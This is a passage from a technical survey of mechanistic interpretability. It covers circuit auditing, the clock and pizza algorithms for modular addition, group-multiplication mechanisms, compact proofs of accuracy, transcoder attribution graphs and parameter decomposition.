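*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared auditing guidelines, which researchers would develop on a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results. The paper illustrates the need with an imaginary study of a model that flags urgent medical cases. In the study, patching raises the probability of "urgent", but auditors find that several of the supposedly important components have no effect, or a negative one, on the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent". For example, if patching doubles the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and that of "not urgent" from 20% to 40%, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the logit difference.

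Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model reads an account of a circuit and checks it for ten kinds of evidence. A sample account of an indirect-object circuit passed eight checks and failed the other two because it did not test several seeds or explore relationships between components. The tool checks only what the account reports, so it could pass a study with a badly chosen metric, and a proper audit has to rerun the experiments.

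Suppose a paper claims that 40 edges are the mechanism by which a small language model labels patients' messages "urgent" or "routine". The table shows invented results from an audit of this claim.

| Check | Result | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Patching the edges changes the logit difference as well as the probability of "urgent" | The edges affect the decision |
| New data | The circuit matches the model on 94% of new messages from the same clinic but 76% from another | The claim covers only the first clinic |
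| Necessity | Ablating the circuit lowers the model's accuracy from 96% to 71%, where guessing gives 50% | Other parts can do some of the work |
| Resampled prompts | Average overlap is 0.58, and 22 edges appear in at least 90 of 100 runs | Only those 22 edges are well established |
| Random networks | In 100 copies with random layers, the best circuit labels 68% of messages correctly | p = 1/101, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the result |
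| Planted circuits | On InterpBench, 30% of the edges the search returns are wrong | About 12 of the 40 edges may be irrelevant, if the error rate carries over |
| Alternatives | A second circuit matches the model on 93% of messages and shares four edges with the first | The first circuit is not "the" mechanism |

The paper could still claim that, for messages from this clinic, these 40 edges reproduce 94% of the model's labels when the other connections carry resampled activations, but not that removing the edges would stop the model from labelling messages. If it also says that one of the heads detects chest pain, it needs a separate interchange intervention to test that description.

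## Networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers have come closest to completely explaining small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks. Training sets the weights, as in a language model, but the mathematics of the task is known and researchers can run the network on every possible input. The most studied task is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

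### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a kind of delay called grokking.

They concluded that the trained network treats numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The algorithm then has four steps:

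1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up these scores for several frequencies.

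A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. When p is prime, that happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the right answer always gets the highest score. For example, with p = 5, the sum 3 + 4 leaves remainder 2:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
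| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but with p = 113 the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Adding frequencies widens the gap because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The first evidence for this account is that the embeddings are periodic functions of the input number. They contain only six frequencies of substantial size, and later layers use five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93–98% of the variance in the MLP activations.

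Nanda and colleagues also ablated frequencies in the output. Removing any of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

This is much better evidence than researchers have for most circuits in language models, because it covers the weights as well as the outputs. But the account is incomplete. A simple formula in one frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well and the other 79 less well, and it does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply. The fall in loss after the ablation also shows that the network does something besides the algorithm, which slightly harms its performance.

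### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and reported a second one. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply signals that depend on the two inputs. The other had constant attention, so it could only add the two embeddings before the MLP layer.

Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives their midpoint:

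midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. The neurons can then double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. The clock algorithm's score lacks the first factor, which shrinks to zero when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several circles with different frequencies mostly solves the problem, since inputs that are opposite on one circle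 are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

Two measurements distinguish the algorithms:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly an output score responds to small changes in the two embeddings | 99.37% | 33.36% |
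| Distance irrelevance: variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one depends on the other. When the researchers isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

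Both networks solve the task, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and saw an abrupt change from pizza to clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that met their criterion for circles, and the others formed lines or more complicated curves that nobody had explained. Among deeper transformers, 12% or less met the criterion. The clock and the pizza therefore describe only a minority of these networks.

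### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

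The theorem applies only to a modulus with suitable factors, and a prime has none. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version. Suppose p = 11 and the right answer is 0. A cosine of frequency 3 is positive on the candidates 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8, and a cosine of frequency 2 is positive on 0, 1, 5, 6 and 10. Each set is an "approximate coset", a set of numbers at which the cosine has similar values. Only 0 is in both. A network adds the cosines instead of intersecting the sets, but the effect is similar.

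They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough for p = 59 to give the right answer a 90% chance of leading by at least 10% of its own score. For p = 10,000, nine are enough.

McCracken and colleagues' experiments support the comparison with the theorem. Networks trained modulo 66, a composite number, tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. Across many networks, replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted cosines also left accuracy at 100%. But one-layer MLPs without trained embeddings learn about p/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithm of p, and the researchers do not know why.

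Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. They can share an algorithm in the sense that two programs can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. The shared description helps predict how many frequencies a new network will learn, but it is not enough to predict which inputs will get weak scores, because that depends on the factor found only in the pizza formula. A more abstract description also rules out fewer mechanisms, so more networks can fit it.

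In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the supposed clock networks are pizzas too, a stronger claim that does not depend on the level of description. They looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. These inputs would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, but would fill a disc if they were midpoints. The researchers found discs in both networks they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues, and similar results in hundreds they trained themselves. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

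They also prove that a clock cannot occur if each first-layer neuron receives one cosine of a plus one cosine of b. This is nearly the same as assuming that no multiplication has happened yet, so the measurements matter more than the proof, and they are good evidence against the original account of where the angles are added. The two kinds of network still differ, because a network that used only the sum of the embeddings would have symmetric gradients, and the one with ordinary attention does not. That difference could matter little in practice, since gradients also reflect how a network would respond to vectors that are not the embedding of any number.

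### A nearly complete account of a two-layer network

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer what they call a "full mechanistic interpretation" of a simpler network without attention. They trained 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's input and output weights form cosine waves of the same frequency, with the output wave shifted by twice as much as the input wave. Each neuron contributes the correct signal plus unwanted terms, most of which cancel when summed over many neurons with different shifts.

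In an idealised version of the network, the score for candidate c, up to an overall scale, is

−1 + (p/2)·[c = x + y] + (p/4)·[c = 2x] + (p/4)·[c = 2y]

Each bracket is 1 if its equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, scores 10.5. The candidates 6 and 16 score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The explanation therefore predicts which wrong answers will score highest, which the description "adds modulo 23" does not.

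The derivation assumes that neurons square their inputs and that their shifts are exactly balanced. To justify replacing ReLU with a square, He and colleagues changed the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| or z² but fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with z or z³. This makes sense because ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, and the linear terms cancel across the neurons.

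They also explain why different seeds give different neurons. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which then grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to start out large, with its input and output waves already well aligned. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same one-frequency neurons in networks that add two remainders at once, such as remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5.

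### Two readings of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of group multiplication. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in sequence is equivalent to a single operation in the set, and every operation has an inverse. A harder example is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the order of the operations matters. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the result of doing one after the other.

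In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain such networks using representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to every operation g so that ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the matrix is then the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

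In the standard representation of S5, the trace of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, minus one. The right answer leaves all five in place and scores 4, while an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2. In the main network, this representation and one other explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The choice of representations varied across seeds, and *Math for AI Safety* (2026) still lists predicting that choice as an open problem. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a family of mechanisms, but that studying one network does not show which of these mechanisms another will use.

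Stander and colleagues studied the same task and gave a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). On their account, each neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular set, called a coset. One such set contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined rearrangement is in the set; otherwise, the neuron can fire and make the answers in the set less likely. Stander and colleagues warned that more than one theory can be consistent with such observations.

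### How the two readings fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons combine. Their own account, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, is easiest to follow for the standard representation. Suppose we rearrange objects among five places, first by y and then by x. Each place has a fixed number v, and there is one neuron for each pair of places (i, j), which makes 25. The neuron's activation is

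ReLU(v[x⁻¹(i)] − v[y(j)])

Here y(j) is the place to which y moves the object at place j, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x moves an object to place i. If these are the same place, the combined rearrangement moves the object at j to i, and the neuron is off. When the neuron is on, it subtracts 4/5 of its activation from the score of every candidate that moves j to i, and adds 1/5 of it to the score of every other candidate.

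All candidate answers receive the same baseline score. The right answer keeps all of it, because the neurons for its five moves are all off. If the five numbers are all different, every wrong answer scores below the baseline. The differences inside the ReLUs for its five moves add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and that neuron lowers the score. In a version with three places numbered 0, 1 and 3, the five wrong answers score 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 below the baseline.

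Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit their account if and only if they fit both earlier descriptions. Their account also explains why networks learn one representation of S5 much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common representation needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, and the results were in the same direction as before. Since interventions had not settled the dispute, Wu and colleagues turned to a different kind of test.

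### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher uses an explanation to write a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but is slow. A good explanation should give a high bound with much less computation. The program must return a valid bound for any weights, so a bad explanation can lower the bound but not make it false.

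For example, an explanation might describe an idealised network in which the right answer leads by 3 points on some input. If the program can show that the real network's deviations reduce this lead by at most 2, the real network must also give the right answer. If the deviations could reduce it by 4, the program cannot count the input as correct, even if the network answers correctly.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their explanation is that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

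| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| Use the explanation of each part as well | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

The second strategy takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a network of this type that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on related inputs with four. The third strategy takes even less computation, but its bound is lower because the explanation omits small effects in the real network, and the proof has to use worst-case values for them. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were generally higher for networks that fitted the explanation better.

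Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for evaluating explanations from any method, since the bound reflects an explanation's accuracy and the computation the proof requires reflects its simplicity. This is an advantage over faithfulness scores, which do not measure how much an explanation simplifies the network.

### Comparing the explanations of group multiplication

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the bounds from three programs:

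| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

Their program is faster partly because, in the idealised network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so one pair of inputs represents all 14,400 pairs.

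The bound averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half. Many of the networks in the second half did not fit the account. In some, the numbers v varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, neurons for some pairs of places were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%.

All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so from those descriptions alone, researchers would have seemed to understand every network. The failed proofs showed that they did not understand all of them, which is the best argument for using the method to test whether an explanation is complete.

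A high bound establishes that an explanation, together with the measured deviations from it, is enough to guarantee the behaviour on the stated share of inputs. It does not show that the explanation is unique, because the bound concerns only accuracy, and two explanations at different levels of detail could both support good proofs. Nor does a low bound refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that their proof for the coset account may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, and that the account still explains part of what the networks do.

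### Obstacles to larger networks

Researchers knew what to look for in these networks because mathematicians had already worked out group theory. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that there is no known algorithm of this kind to compare a network with even for some other modular operations. Known mechanisms can still help researchers recognise parts of larger systems. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained on a more complex arithmetic task and found a neuron that almost perfectly matches the theory of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in a model that draws the answer as an image.

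The work is also slow. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual effort to analyze one small transformer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to applying compact proofs to larger models is the difficulty of writing them by hand.

Accumulating errors would remain a problem even if the proofs were automated. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Depth makes this worse. If each of ten layers could at worst double an earlier error, the proof would have to allow for a 1,024-fold increase, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. They suggest replacing guarantees with estimates of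 what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as a correct output. Such a statement is easy to write for addition modulo 113, but nobody has one for most of what people ask a language model to do.

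## Explaining the weights compared with explaining the behaviour

A compact proof applies to one particular set of weights, but nobody can yet write one for a large language model. Researchers have tried two other approaches for larger models. One is to train a more readable stand-in that imitates the model, and then explain the stand-in. That explanation may fit the model's behaviour but describe a different network that behaves the same way. The other approach is to split the model's own weights into parts.

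### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

An SAE reconstructs the same activations that it reads, so it describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder instead reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to break computations that involve MLP layers into circuits. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes

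a = ReLU(W_enc·x)

ŷ = W_dec·a

Here x is the MLP layer's input vector, a contains the activations of the transcoder's latents, and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's true output y. As with an SAE, training balances accuracy against sparsity, and there are usually far more latents than neurons.

Transcoders make circuits easier to trace because they replace the MLP layer's nonlinear step. If we also hold attention fixed, only linear steps remain between one layer's latents and the next layer's, so we can calculate each latent's contribution to another by multiplication.

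Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec(1→ℓ)·a_1 + W_dec(2→ℓ)·a_2 + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ)·a_ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in layer 1.

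### How closely the stand-in matches

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then ran the research model with transcoders in place of all its MLP layers. This "replacement model" gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, a figure that Barez and colleagues still cite in their 2026 survey. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

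A stand-in that is wrong this often is a poor guide to any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run, freeze them, and add an error term to each layer's output to make up the difference between the transcoder and the original. If the true output along some direction is 5 and the latents supply 4, the error term supplies the missing 1. These corrections guarantee that the new version matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right.

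An attribution graph shows how the corrected model reached its answer. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. If a "Dallas" latent has activation 4 and its connection to a "Texas" latent has weight 0.5, the edge has strength 2. A latent's total input is the sum of all the edges into it. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

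*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and Texas combined with latents for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". It also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore seems to work out the answer in two steps and to use a direct association at the same time.

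### What error terms and frozen attention hide

An error term affects later nodes, but the graph does not show what caused it or what it represents. Lindsey and colleagues' method therefore works badly where the transcoder works badly. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

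Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error terms. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents and tokens. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that researchers can trace all the way from the prompt to the output. If each of two steps is 80% explained, researchers can trace only 64% of the influence through both. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores measure how much of the stand-in researchers can read, but not whether the original model works the same way.

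Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not why the model attended to it, which is the most interesting part of the explanation here. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of interactions between latents.

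The graphs also omit inactive latents, although an answer can depend on a latent being suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that familiar names switch off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these latents are missing from the graph, for example by comparing it with the graph for an unknown name. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases.

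### Testing the graph in the original model

Lindsey and colleagues use the graph to form hypotheses and then test them in the original model, because the graph describes the stand-in. When they suppressed the Dallas latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Texas latents weakened but the "say a capital" latents hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

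The change of answer is good evidence that the two-step path exists in the original model. Some of the other agreement is automatic, because the researchers' patching method holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer therefore have to match the graph. For this reason, they regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. They also freeze attention patterns during these tests, so the tests do not show how an intervention would normally change attention.

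The results on arithmetic were less consistent. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku that calculated the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

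Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When they made the same change in the corrected stand-in and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects differed more with each further layer, especially in size. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain, even though long chains make it useful as an account of reasoning.

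### A perfect match by a different route

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology. An experiment on mice explains something about mice, and we need further evidence to apply the result to people. Similarly, an attribution graph first explains the transcoder, and we need further evidence to apply that explanation to the original model. Matching outputs are not enough, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

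Training the transcoder to match the original at every layer, not just at the end, limits how far the two can differ, but even a transcoder that replaces a single layer can use the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately, and repeated one data point in the training data. The transcoders learned a latent specifically for that point, although the layer treated it like any other.

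A simplified version has three inputs between 0 and 1, and a layer that computes ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x3). In the training data, at most one input is above zero, except for the frequently repeated point (1, 1, 1). The stand-in has four latents:

f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)

f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

f3 = ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2)

f4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

Its three outputs are f1 + f4, f2 + f4 and f3 + f4.

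| Input | Layer's output | Stand-in's active latents | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | f1 | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | f4 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) |

The stand-in is exactly right on all the training data and wrong on (1, 1, 0), which the data do not contain. The sparsity penalty favours the stand-in over a copy of the layer because it needs only one latent on (1, 1, 1), while the copy would need three.

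The difference also shows when the input changes slightly. If we lower x1 from 1 to 0.9 at the point (1, 1, 1), only the first of the layer's outputs falls, whereas all three of the stand-in's outputs fall. Olah therefore tried penalising the transcoder for responding to small changes differently from the layer, and this removed the memorised latent in his toy model. He calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because part of a layer's response to small changes may be a by-product of superposition.

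Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in more ways because they can skip steps. A latent for Dallas could write "Texas" into an early layer's output and also write "Austin" directly into a later one. The transcoder would then match the original model's outputs at both layers without a second latent that turns Texas into Austin. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this shortcut in a small Boolean network with a known multi-step mechanism, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

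The Sacramento experiment can detect this error. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had used only the shortcut, replacing Texas with California would have left the answer as "Austin". A researcher who relied on the graph alone could not have ruled out that the model used only the shortcut.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the network's own weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for parts that add up to it:

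θ = P1 + P2 + … + PC

They call this requirement faithfulness to the parameters. It is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, because parts that add up to the network's weights will always reproduce its behaviour when all of them are switched on, but a stand-in can reproduce the behaviour with quite different weights. They also require minimality, which means that as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the output on each input, and simplicity, which means that each part contains as little machinery as possible.

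Parameter faithfulness requires the parts to sum to the network's weights, which by itself hardly narrows the choice of decomposition. We can write any weight matrix W as M + (W − M), where M is any matrix of the same shape, so infinitely many sets of parts have the right sum. We therefore have to choose among them by minimality and simplicity.

The two-neuron layer that stores three features at 120-degree angles shows how this works. Its weight matrix is

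W = [1 −0.5 −0.5; 0 0.866 −0.866]

Each column of W is one feature's direction and each row is one neuron. The network compresses an input x to W·x, then computes ReLU(Wᵀ·W·x) as an estimate of x. The table compares three ways to split W when one feature is active at a time. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can write to, so a rank-1 part is the simplest possible.

| Split of W | Parts needed for features 1, 2 and 3 | Rank of each part |
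|---|---|---|
| A single part, W itself | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| One part per neuron | 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
| One part per feature | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

In all three splits, the parts add up to W, but only the split by feature does well on both simplicity and minimality. Keeping W as a single part fails on simplicity. Splitting by neuron fails on minimality because features 2 and 3 need both neurons. For example, with only the second neuron's part switched on, the network recovers feature 2 with a strength of 0.75 instead of 1.

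Braun and colleagues trained their parts by gradient descent. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed, kept the parts that contributed most, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. In three toy models with known mechanisms, including one of this kind, the method recovered the mechanisms with small errors. But each part was as large as the whole network, so the method required too much computation for language models.

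### Making sure that unused parts are unused

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that needs less compute and splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece, u·vᵀ, measures how far the incoming activations point along v and outputs that amount along u. A separate network predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is for each input. Training scales the unnecessary pieces down by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

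The random amounts matter because switching off all the unnecessary pieces together is too lenient a test. Consider a layer that copies a two-number vector, so that its weight matrix is the identity matrix, and three possible inputs: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The natural split has one piece for each coordinate, so the third input needs two pieces. We can reduce this to one by adding a piece Q that exists only to copy the third input, along with −Q to keep the total unchanged:

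identity = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] + Q − Q, where Q = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

Each input now needs only one rank-one piece, and the pieces still add up to the right matrix, but Q is a memorised answer that we invented. If we switch the first coordinate's piece back on while using Q for the third input, the output becomes (1.2, 0.8), so that piece does matter for this input. This solution is therefore excluded if we require the output to stay the same whichever combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces is switched on.

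*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument against an enormous lookup table with one part per training example. Without the stricter requirement, such a table could satisfy parameter faithfulness while revealing nothing about how the network works.

This approach can also handle network A's cancelling pair, whose neurons both look necessary when we ablate them one at a time. We can decompose the pair's weights into one piece that feeds both neurons equally and another that takes the difference between their activations. That difference is always zero, so we can scale either piece down by any amount without changing the output. The decomposition then includes the pair's weights while correctly showing that they are unnecessary.

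### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the method up to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, searches for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces that do the most damage and trains against those as well as random ones. They allowed for 38,912 pieces across 24 weight matrices, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. The decomposition used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 necessary at each token position.

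The pieces reproduce the model's predictions only approximately:

| Pieces switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the small remainder | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces rated above zero | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. So although the pieces together account for almost all of the weights, the few that the method selects for each input leave out much of the computation.

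The search for damaging combinations also shows how far the method is from its goal. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160 steps, so removing the wrong combination of "unnecessary" pieces ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many inactive pieces, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

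More encouragingly, the number of pieces VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, as the number available rose eightfold. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly every latent they had. VPD also needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for the same loss when each used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives.

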